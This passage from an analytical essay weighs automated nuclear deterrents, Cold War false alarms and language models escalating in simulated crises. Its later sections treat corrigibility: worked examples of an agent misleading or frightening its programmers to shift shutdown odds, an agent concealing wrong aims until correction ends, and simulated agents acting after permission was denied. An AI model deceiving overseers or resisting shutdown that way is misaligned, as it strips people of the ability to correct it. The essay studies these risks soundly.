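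Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists the reasons Petrov later gave. He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, produced false alarms. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the site Podvig runs, adds that the system's designers were particularly proud that computers rather than people made the assessment, so contradicting the computer took courage.

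Podvig thinks Petrov deserves the praise he gets, but that the false alarm was extremely unlikely to have led to the nuclear war he is popularly credited with preventing. The early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all had command centres above his, and any of them could have recognised the error. Even if they had all believed the alarm, the leadership could have gone no further than issuing the preliminary command, because the Soviet plan was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching.

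A device set to launch when the satellites reported several missiles would have launched that night, whereas one that waited for explosions would not have, whoever was on duty. Petrov's alarm is therefore better evidence for using a slow trigger than for keeping a person at the console. But a slow trigger has to survive the attack before it can fire, and an owner who doubts that it will has a reason to launch on warning. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, although Podvig notes that the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

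Yarynich described a different kind of error, in which a technical fault in the mid-1970s sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one, the headquarters of a missile division, obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake. Yarynich called the order a "preliminary command", but Podvig explains that he meant an order to raise readiness, not the one that connects the launch system. Even if all thirty had obeyed, the missiles would still have needed the true preliminary command and then a launch order.

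Machines that obeyed any properly formatted order would have put the whole force on alert. But officers who ignore a false order may also ignore a real one. Perimeter avoided this problem by bypassing the missile crews, but that also removed people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

### A simulated attack and a 46-cent chip

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call from his military assistant saying that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from Robert Gates, a later CIA director, who heard it from Brzezinski. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when his assistant called again to say that other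 warning systems showed no launches. Software simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles.

Petrov's argument that the attack was too small to be real would not have revealed this false alarm. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had every sign of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations within minutes, and exposed the error because neither showed an attack.

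A rule based only on NORAD's display would have triggered a launch that night. Also requiring confirmation from the satellites and radars would have prevented it, and a computer can apply that requirement as well as a person can. The most senior person involved was ready to recommend retaliation.

A smaller fault caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to check that the line was working. A faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed on 3 June minute by minute.

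At 2:25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 a duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, but the Pentagon's command centre still opened a conference call at 2:39. Ten minutes later it raised the call to a threat assessment conference, one step below bringing in the president, although by then every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2:58.

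At one point a display showed 220 missiles that "had already impacted". A system set to launch only after impacts would have launched too, if its impact reports had come through the same line. Adding launch conditions helps only if a single failure can't satisfy them all. Perimeter had its own seismic and other sensors, which would have protected it against this particular fault.

NORAD then returned its computers to the same configuration to reproduce the error, which reappeared on 6 June. The Department of Defense admitted in *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, that a program installed to catch a repeat of the error had not identified it immediately. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

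*Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little, because officers who could see satellite and radar data showing no attack still gave great weight to the faulty display. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, call this excessive trust in machines "automation bias". Their example is American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with people in the loop both times.

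In 1980 there were other barriers. The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that missiles could not launch, and bombers could not fly past a set line in the far north, without a direct order from the president. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". That was a fair description of June 1980, but it is harder to accept for November 1979.

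### How rare a false trigger has to be

In the worked example, an owner without a device loses 10 when an attack comes. If attacks would otherwise come with a yearly probability *a*, the owner's expected loss is 10*a* a year. Now suppose the owner has a device that is certain to retaliate and that deters every attack, but has a yearly chance *f* of a false trigger. (Earlier, *f* stood for the chance that deterrence fails.) A false trigger starts the war the owner wanted to avoid and costs it 100. The device pays only if 100*f* is less than 10*a*, which means

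*f* < *a* / 10.

An owner who expects an attack about once every twenty years can accept a false trigger no more than about once every two hundred years. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one false trigger in thirty years is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 percent.

| Yearly chance of attack without the device (*a*) | Highest acceptable *f* | Chance of a false trigger in 30 years at that limit |
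|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 2% | 45% |

The last row shows that someone who feared an American first strike as much as Korobushin did would accept a very unreliable machine. Nobody can measure *a* either.

Most of the calculation's omissions make the device look better than it is. If 5 percent of attacks happen despite the device, the limit for *a* = 5% falls from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. The owner may also lose more than 100 from a false trigger, because the adversary hasn't yet used any of its weapons. The calculation ignores the adversary's losses, even though the adversary has done nothing in a false alarm. It also uses the same probabilities for every year, although attacks and misread signals are both more likely in a crisis.

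Schelling's advice to use the smallest threat that works would make false alarms less dangerous. In the example, a device that retaliates only one time in ten still deters, and its sensors could give false alarms ten times as often for the same risk of accidental war.

It is very hard to establish whether any real device would meet the limit. No fully automatic device has a known service record, and even a long record without false triggers would prove little. Thirty years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an *f* of almost 10 percent a year. Showing that *f* is below 0.5 percent a year at the same confidence level would take about 600 years without a false trigger.

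Past false alarms give a rough idea of how many a device would have to reject. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, citing a Senate report, states that American command centres conferred over 1,500 to 2,000 events a year in 1979 and 1980. Officers judged fewer than 100 of these a year to be possible threats to North America. If 100 such events a year reached a device, it would have to reject all but one in 20,000 to keep *f* at 0.5 percent.

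Engineers can't test for this by replaying old failures, because the next one tends to have a different cause. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists the threat assessment conferences held between October 1979 and June 1980. Besides the simulated attack and the faulty chip, the causes included a spent rocket falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch that seemed to be headed for the United States. The auditors thought NORAD could have prevented the computer failures, but they expected errors like those over the rocket and the Soviet launch to recur, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

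The computer failures were hard to study afterwards. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander acknowledged that nobody could replicate exactly how the simulated attack had reached the live display, and the suspected chip did not fail again when tested. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that target doesn't cover a device that has full authority to launch and acts on bad data.

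### When both sides have a device

Suppose the adversary builds a device too, and each machine fires only if the other side attacks. The two threats are compatible, and it makes little difference who built first. But each country is exposed to the other's errors, because if one device fires by mistake, the other will retaliate as designed.

If *f* is 0.5 percent for each device and faults are independent, the chance that at least one fires by mistake within thirty years is about 26 percent. Each government, deciding alone, still finds that its own device passes the *a*/10 test, because it can't remove the risk from the other one. But both are better off than they would be with no devices only if *f* is below *a*/20. When *f* is between *a*/20 and *a*/10, each government can make a defensible decision and both still end up worse off.

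The order of moves matters when the two commitments conflict. Suppose two states claim the same strait, and each can program its fleet to patrol there and attack any of the other's warships it finds. If neither does, they share the strait and both score 0. If one commits and the other finds out in time, the second can stay out and lose 10 or sail in and lose 100. It stays out, and the first gains 10. If both commit, the fleets fight and each side loses 100.

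Each state therefore wants to commit first. It also has a reason to avoid hearing from the other until it has done so, because if it learned that the other had already committed, it would have to give way. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*. He argued that agents who care only about consequences will give in to a threat that is already fixed, and will expect others to do the same. Each is then tempted to commit as early as possible, before learning much about the other side or thinking carefully about the commitment.

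If neither state can find out in time what the other has done, each has to guess. Let *r* be the chance that the other has already committed. The expected payoff is 10 × (1 − *r*) − 100*r* for committing and −10*r* for waiting, so committing is better as long as *r* is below 10 percent. If both reason this way and neither has an advantage, then in the stable outcome each commits 10 percent of the time. They both commit, and fight, in one crisis out of a hundred. Each loses 1 on average, which is worse than the 0 they would get if neither could commit.

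The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this more generally in his 1982 paper *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit themselves, without knowing how hard it will be to back down later. Both may rationally try, and if neither can then back down, they fail to reach an agreement that would have helped them both. Two fleets that ignore all messages, even from their own governments, would fight even after both governments had discovered the mistake.

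### Caution, and the incident nobody ordered

Knowing about both devices might make both governments more careful. Belyakov relied on this effect in his proposal to notify the adversary when the automatic system was on. A state that knows a machine is monitoring it can keep its ships away from the line and give notice of missile tests. Podvig sees some evidence that the risk of escalation over Ukraine has made all parties more cautious, though he also thinks a catastrophic misunderstanding is more likely than it has been for decades.

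Governments can also learn from false alarms. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in Russia's early-warning system, most likely because Norway's advance notice never reached the radar operators. Norway then changed its notification procedure. Governments that share a fear of the devices have good reason to take such precautions, which lower the chance of a false trigger.

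But caution mostly affects what governments choose to do. Suppose a nuclear warhead explodes by accident at a base near a border. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident. The other government could help by explaining what happened. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* includes a 1976 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on "NUCFLASH" messages for nuclear incidents that might otherwise start a war.

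A device that ignores the adversary's messages would also ignore an explanation that an explosion was accidental. If one explosion is enough to trigger the device, it will fire no matter how much both governments want to avoid war. The owner could require five explosions, as Kahn imagined, so that a single accident would not trigger it. But an adversary that knew the rule could then use four bombs without setting off the device.

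On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in Colorado set off an American alert that neither government had ordered. Reporters later asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might raise their own alert and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviets "have the safeguards we do", according to the National Security Archive. If a Soviet device had counted bombers starting their engines as a sign of attack, the faulty chip would have moved it closer to launching. Shared knowledge of the danger might have made Carter and Brezhnev more careful, but neither would have had time to act. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers about two minutes after the first false reading, before any conference had met.

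## What happens when the machine's own aims are wrong

In June 1980, a failed chip gave false numbers to officers who did not want to start a war, and correct readings from the satellites and radars were enough to end the alert. Correct readings would not help if a machine received them but acted on an aim its owner never meant to give it.

### From a trigger to an agent

Kahn's five-bomb trigger leaves almost nothing to interpret. A trained agent guarding a coast would have to decide whether forty enemy ships are an invasion fleet or an exercise, and whether a cyberattack on a power station should trigger a response. An owner might want an agent that makes such judgments, since an adversary that knows a fixed rule can stop just short of it. But nobody writes down the rule the agent learns, and it may match the owner's intention on the training examples but differ from it elsewhere.

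*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) mentions an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It did what the researchers had asked for, but presumably would have failed in a room without computers.

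A war is likely to put an agent in situations its training did not cover. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of opponents can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. League and Dawson report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that in a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A machine trained on Cold War histories might similarly treat a new crisis as a repeat of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

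The machine may also learn a launch rule that depends on something irrelevant, which no general would knowingly approve. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine language models played a nuclear-armed country competing for a fictional resource with a rival that had only conventional forces, and only the language of the game varied. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

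Unlike a fixed trigger, an agent that plans can also act before anyone crosses the line. Drones rewarded for keeping a strait empty might mine the enemy's harbour in peacetime, or send their owner alarming reports that make an order to withdraw less likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

The most detailed evidence on how AI agents respond to nuclear threats comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was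 an accident.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. 76 percent of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and all-out nuclear war happened three times. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes the 95 percent as the share of games with nuclear threats. That is also correct, because the paper gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

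Threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and only 18 percent of the time at the threshold of tactical use. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Refusing to concede would be disastrous in a machine with the wrong aims, though an owner who wanted a machine that resisted threats might find this result encouraging.

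GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost every game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Anyone who had tested it only on the open-ended games would have thought it unusually restrained. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

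In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The simulation's accident rule turned the order into all-out war. Another of the three all-out wars also began when an accident compounded an extreme choice. Such an accident does little harm when a system is behaving cautiously, so dangerous aims also make ordinary faults more dangerous.

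Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. Their 76 escalation scenarios offered five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use, and each model answered every version of every question five times. Depending on the model, they threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of answers and chose to use it in under 2 percent. This looks much milder than Payne's result, partly because a game involves many decisions and an opponent who retaliates. The Gemini model chose nuclear use 1.9 percent of the time. If it made 20 independent decisions at that rate, it would have about a 32 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at least once.

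The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adversary facing such a machine could not learn which actions would trigger a nuclear response. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be sound strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

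Researchers disagree about why models escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that older models occasionally used nuclear weapons in scenarios that began without conflict. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the training texts, because strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

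League and Dawson suspect the design of the games. Their AI players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis and used nuclear weapons only in a third, which gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot separate the two explanations. Neither explanation would reassure the owner of an automated deterrent, because the machine would have an explicit objective, and much of what it could learn about pursuing it would come from the literature on threats.

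Panda and Reddie are right that games between language models provide little evidence of how human leaders would behave. The games are more relevant to a machine that makes the decisions itself, but they used general-purpose models playing invented leaders, and a military would train its own system. The experiments can't show how often such a system would go wrong, but they give good reason to doubt that restraint in one set of tests will carry over to a different kind of crisis.

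### The paradox

An owner that commits itself through a trained agent faces the following argument.

1. An adversary believes an automated threat only to the extent that it expects nobody to stop the machine after an attack.
2. If the owner can stop or change the machine at all, it can do so after an attack, and the adversary can put pressure on it to do so.
3. To make the threat believable, the owner therefore has to give up its means of stopping or changing the machine.
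4. When the owner switches on a trained agent, it cannot be sure that the agent has the aims it intended.
5. If the aims are wrong, the owner will need the means it gave up.
6. So the more firmly the owner commits itself, the less it can do about an agent whose aims are wrong.

Hammond and colleagues write that such deterrent commitments "may only be credible to the extent that a human cannot intervene", which they say gives people more reason to hand decisions to AI agents. They cite Perimeter as a historical example and call it automatic and largely irrevocable, but that description better fits the design the Soviet Union rejected than the one it put into service.

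Kahn's Doomsday Machine failed his test of controllability for a similar reason, but its owner would have known what rule it followed. The fourth premise comes from using a trained agent.

A threat doesn't need to be certain to deter, which is a possible objection to the first premise. In the worked example, a chance of retaliation just above 9 percent is enough. But if the owner can stop the machine, the adversary would put the chance near zero, as it would if a president kept the decision to retaliate. The second premise is more vulnerable, because it would fail if an override could work for malfunctions but not for surrender, and the adversary could tell.

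### Closing the levers

The simplest way to intervene is to order the machine to stop, but the designer can remove that option by leaving out the stop code or the receiver that would accept it. Keeping the code does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Hammond and colleagues note that when an American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Still, keeping an override gives people a chance to do better next time.

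The owner or the adversary could also cut the machine's power or destroy it. To prevent this, the designer buries the equipment, gives it its own power supply and spreads copies over many sites. More drastically, the designer could make the machine treat tampering or a lost connection as an attack. That would deter saboteurs but also make a careless repair dangerous.

Retraining would let a government correct the machine's aims without giving up the weapon. But the government could also retrain it to do nothing, and an adversary could demand that. Removing this option means storing the trained program where nobody can rewrite it. The government then can't fix even faults that have nothing to do with surrender, such as a tendency to mistake ferries for landing craft.

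These three levers act on the machine from outside. The others depend on how the agent itself responds to what people tell it.

Someone could threaten the agent with punishment. A computer has no family or property to lose, but an agent that plans has a reason to avoid destruction, because it can't pursue its aim afterwards. The designer can make such threats ineffective by training the agent to carry out its task whatever happens to it, but then the owner can't discipline it either.

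An adversary could offer a bargain, such as withdrawing half its ships if the drones let the rest through. The owner might offer the agent more ships next year in return for standing down today. To rule out both bargains, the designer trains the agent to accept only full compliance with the original condition.

Finally, the adversary could appeal to the agent by explaining that its own captain had made a navigation error. The designer can remove the radio channel or train the agent to disregard such messages. Removing the channel is more reliable, but an agent that has to interpret a crisis needs sources of information, and an adversary can put a message into almost any of them.

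Training is a weak way to make an agent unresponsive to threats. An agent that ignored every threat in its training may still give in to one that nobody thought to try, just as some models changed their recommendations when the language changed. An enemy has good reason to search for such a threat. The owner could therefore end up with a machine that it can't stop but that a resourceful enemy can manipulate.

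If the designer succeeds in making the AI unresponsive, neither the adversary nor the owner can influence it. Suppose the drones in the strait begin sinking neutral freighters and the adversary's patrol boats. The two governments agree by telephone to a ceasefire at noon. The adversary's captains stop firing when ordered, but the drones cannot receive an order to stop.

The adversary would normally threaten the drones' owner with greater harm unless the attacks stopped, or offer it something in return for stopping them. Neither can work if the owner is unable to stop them. The adversary can only use brute force, and if it attacks the drones, they may record the attack as proof that the enemy has crossed the line. A ceasefire requires someone on each side who can promise to stop and keep that promise. Nobody can do that for the drones, even though both governments want the fighting to end.

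*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement between two countries that relied on models like those in the escalation experiments for their decisions. Sealing the models against correction would make enforcement harder still, because even a government that wanted to honour the treaty could not make its models comply.

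### How much misalignment an owner can afford

The worked example already includes *f*, the yearly chance of a false trigger. Let *m* be the yearly chance that the machine causes serious harm because of its own aims or learned rule, with its sensors and hardware working properly. From here on, *f* covers only bad data and faulty equipment, so that no event counts twice. If a misaligned action costs the owner *H*, the device is worth having only if

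100*f* + *H* × *m* < 10*a*,

where *a* is the yearly chance of attack without the device. As before, this assumes that the device deters every attack.

If an owner expects an attack about once every twenty years, 10*a* is 0.5. If *f* is 0.3 percent, false triggers account for 0.3 of this 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for misaligned actions.

| Owner's loss from a misaligned action (*H*) | Highest acceptable *m* | Equivalent to once in |
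|---|---|---|
| 100 (the same as a false trigger) | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 200 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 5,000 years |

*H* can be large because a misaligned agent may keep going. Suppose an owner loses 5 a week, through lost trade and retaliation, while its fleet sinks the wrong ships. If the owner can call the fleet back after a week, it loses 5 and could tolerate an *m* of up to 4 percent. If nobody can call the fleet back and its fuel and ammunition last 40 weeks, the owner loses 200, and *m* has to be below 0.1 percent.

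Misalignment is also harder to measure than false triggers. Warning systems produce hundreds of doubtful signals a year, which engineers can study. A year without incidents is little help in estimating *m* unless the agent faced the kind of situation in which its aims lead it to act wrongly. For example, a thousand successful tests without a deadline would not have revealed how GPT-5.2 behaved when it had one.

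An agent capable enough to understand its situation might even hide that its aims are wrong. Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different aim, it has a reason to act as they wish until they can no longer correct it. A sealed deterrent would have an obvious time to change its behaviour, because its owner gives up the means of correcting it at activation. The argument is theoretical and applies only to agents that can reason about their own training, but it implies that good behaviour before activation would be poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

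If three copies of the same agent vote on whether to attack, the vote can correct random errors but not a bias that all three share. The inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues recorded suggest that random errors are common. For shared bias, League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which makes the answer very precise but still wrong. In 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars could contradict a faulty display because they were different instruments.

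The machines on both sides of a war might share a flaw. Hammond and colleagues note that a handful of leading models could make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look different. If each side's machine has an *m* of 0.1 percent and the causes are independent, the probability that both go wrong in the same year is one in a million. If both have the same flaw and the same crisis triggers it, the probability is one in a thousand.

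A false trigger carries out the threatened retaliation at the wrong time. A misaligned agent can do things that nobody threatened, such as attacking neutral ships or its owner's own forces. A deterrent threat has to include a promise that a country won't be harmed if it complies, and that promise is worthless if the machine may harm the country anyway.

### The case for machines that accept correction

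Researchers who study correctable AI expect that programmers will not get a powerful system's aims right at the first attempt. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off and does not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also keeps itself, and any new agents it builds, open to correction. Soares and colleagues consider failure to achieve this reason enough to abandon a project. The owner of an unstoppable deterrent has deliberately removed the ability to alter it or turn it off.

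Adding a shutdown button to a planning agent is hard because the agent can sometimes expect a higher score by misleading its programmers. Suppose an agent expects to score 50 if it continues its task and 20 if its programmers press the button and it shuts down. If it behaves honestly, there is a 40 percent chance that they will press the button, so its expected score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. If misleading them lowers its task score by 5 points but cuts the chance of shutdown to 10 percent, the agent will mislead them, because its expected score rises to 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 20 = 42.5.

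Raising the reward for shutting down to 80 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now has a reason to frighten its programmers on purpose. Honest behaviour earns an expected 62 points. If the agent can give up 5 points to alarm its programmers and raise the chance of shutdown to 90 percent, its expected reward is 76.5. Setting the reward at exactly 50 removes both incentives in this example, but Soares and colleagues examined more general versions of this approach and found none that met all their requirements.

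The owner of a deterrent could set a low reward for shutting down, which would produce an agent that protects itself from anyone who tries to stop it, including the owner. Existing language models might not obey either. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some simulated agents took catastrophic actions even after a superior had refused permission.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is.

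Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth +50 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 20. If the robot instead leaves its off switch alone and waits, a human who always chooses correctly will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth more, 0.7 × 50 = 35. If the human chooses wrongly 30 percent of the time, waiting is worth 20, the same as acting at once. With a less reliable human, the robot does better by acting without permission. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human mistakenly stops it.

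In the model, therefore, a machine accepts correction because it is unsure of its aim and expects the human to choose well. An automated deterrent has to lack at least one of these traits. A president who cancels the retaliation after an attack is choosing well by this standard, because the country then loses 10 instead of 100. A robot like the one in the model would let the president cancel, and the adversary would know it. To preserve the threat, the designer has to make the machine certain that retaliation is right, or teach it to treat the president's order as a mistake. Either design would also lead the machine to resist an order to stop when it was attacking the wrong ships.

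Even the off-switch model may rely too much on the machine's understanding. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that programmers can give a robot mistaken beliefs about what people want, and the robot may then ignore them when it matters. The paper argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed. On this view, an owner's trust in the machine's aims is no reason to remove the button.

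Keeping an agent stoppable conflicts directly with using it to deter a decapitation strike. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a stop mechanism in which a control centre sends the agent regular messages, and the agent stops if they cease. People can halt the agent by having the centre stop sending, and it also halts if the centre breaks down. In the early Perimeter design, silence would have launched the missiles. A deterrent against decapitation needs silence to trigger a launch, because otherwise an enemy could disable it by killing whoever sends the messages.

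*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement, under which an agent has to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. A deterrent might obey its owner in peacetime but not after an attack. But if the agent decides when peacetime has ended, the owner loses control whenever the agent mistakenly concludes that an attack has happened.

### Objections

An owner could avoid most of the problem by using a fixed rule, which has no aims to go wrong. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. Engineers can also check a fixed rule before switching it on, although an adversary that knows the rule can stay just short of the trigger. The paradox is therefore strongest for threats that require judgement, such as a threat to punish "preparations for an invasion", and quite weak for a threat to retaliate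 only after five nuclear explosions.

A narrow system might also be able to do too little damage for its aims to matter much. A threat can be smaller if it is very likely to be carried out. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 and keep the gain even if the machine punished it. A device that works 90 percent of the time would then have to inflict a loss of just over 11 to deter the attacker, far less than the 100 in the original example. An owner who can deter with twenty armed boats has little reason to connect the same software to nuclear missiles. Even so, the boats could lead to more harm than they do directly, since sinking one neutral warship could bring another country into the war.

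Machines also need power, fuel, ammunition and spare parts, so an owner that has given up its stop code can still stop a drone fleet eventually by refusing to send supplies. This limits *H*, and cutting the 40 weeks to two would reduce the loss from 200 to 10. But refusing supplies doesn't prevent harm on the first day, and a missile needs no supplies after launch. The owner also has a reason to weaken this limit, because a retaliatory system has to work after an attack has destroyed power stations and roads. Its designers will therefore give it reserves, and they have reason to make them large, because an adversary that knows the reserves are small can wait for them to run out.

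The most serious objection is that human leaders can be dangerous and hard to stop too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Someone might say the same of a president who is panicking or drunk. The comparison works only if the machine knows what it should do, and deciding whether an ambiguous attack justifies mass killing is not a clear task like driving safely to school. The usual remedy for an unfit driver is another adult, who can also stop the car if it takes the wrong road.

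People can still try to restrain a dangerous leader in all the ways that the designer blocked for the machine. Colleagues can argue with or remove a leader, enemies can threaten or bargain, and subordinates may refuse an order, as all but one of the Soviet command centres did when they received a false one in the 1970s. These methods often fail. But a deterrent that waits for an attack leaves a leader able to start a war, so the machine's risk adds to the leader's. It could replace that risk only if the leader also gave up the power to order a first strike.

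## Designs that keep some control

A government that worries about its machine's aims will want to keep some control over it. The obvious choice is a coded stop order, but after an attack the government would want to send it, even without pressure from the adversary. Civilian software has the same weakness. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that if a mechanism holds an AI agent to an agreement by altering the agent so that it will take a certain action, the user could shut the agent down.

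A machine with a perfect override therefore can't be fully unresponsive to the adversary. But a threat can deter without being certain, so a machine with an imperfect override could still deter.

### An override that sometimes fails

Schelling criticised the usual view of trip wires, that they either work or don't, as "mistaking two simple extremes for a more complicated range of probabilities". Similarly, a stop button can work some of the time.

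In the worked example, the attacker gains *g* = 10 if the owner yields and loses *c* = 100 if the owner's device retaliates. Suppose the device always fires after an attack unless somebody stops it. The owner will certainly try, because it would rather lose 10 than 100. If the override works with probability *r*, the attacker's expected result is 10*r* − 100(1 − *r*). This is below zero, and the device deters, as long as

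*r* < *c* / (*g* + *c*).

With these numbers the limit is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The owner can keep an override that works nine times out of ten.

| Attacker's gain (*g*) | Attacker's loss (*c*) | Override must work less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

A large threatened loss lets the owner keep a good deal of control, but it doesn't always make the owner safer. If the owner would also lose 1,000 from the larger weapon, one failure in a hundred means an average loss of 10, the same as one failure in ten with the smaller weapon. Similarly, in Schelling's model, halving the chance of a punishment had the same effect as halving its size. The owner gains only if most of the extra loss falls on the adversary.

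An override that works 90 percent of the time can still bring a large benefit. Without an override, an owner that expects an attack about once every twenty years could accept a false trigger only once in two hundred years. If the override stops nine out of ten false launches, the owner could accept a false trigger once in twenty years. For an agent whose misaligned actions would cause a loss of 200, the highest acceptable yearly chance of misalignment, *m*, rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.4 percent.

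These figures assume that the adversary believes *r*. An attacker that thinks the override works 95 percent of the time expects to gain 4.5 and attacks. Its decision also depends on its estimates of *g* and *c*, which the owner can't see. Ellsberg (1968) concluded in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that because such estimates are subjective, successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic. Proving *r* might also be dangerous. Schelling noted that evidence of a commitment can help the other side defeat it, and an enemy that knows how the stop order works may learn to forge it.

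The owner must also be unable to raise *r* secretly. An adversary may suspect a hidden override, and repeated attempts are also a problem. If each attempt works half the time and the owner can make four, the override works 94 percent of the time, which is too often to deter. The designers would have to allow only one attempt, perhaps by having a sealed random device decide at activation whether the stop code will work.

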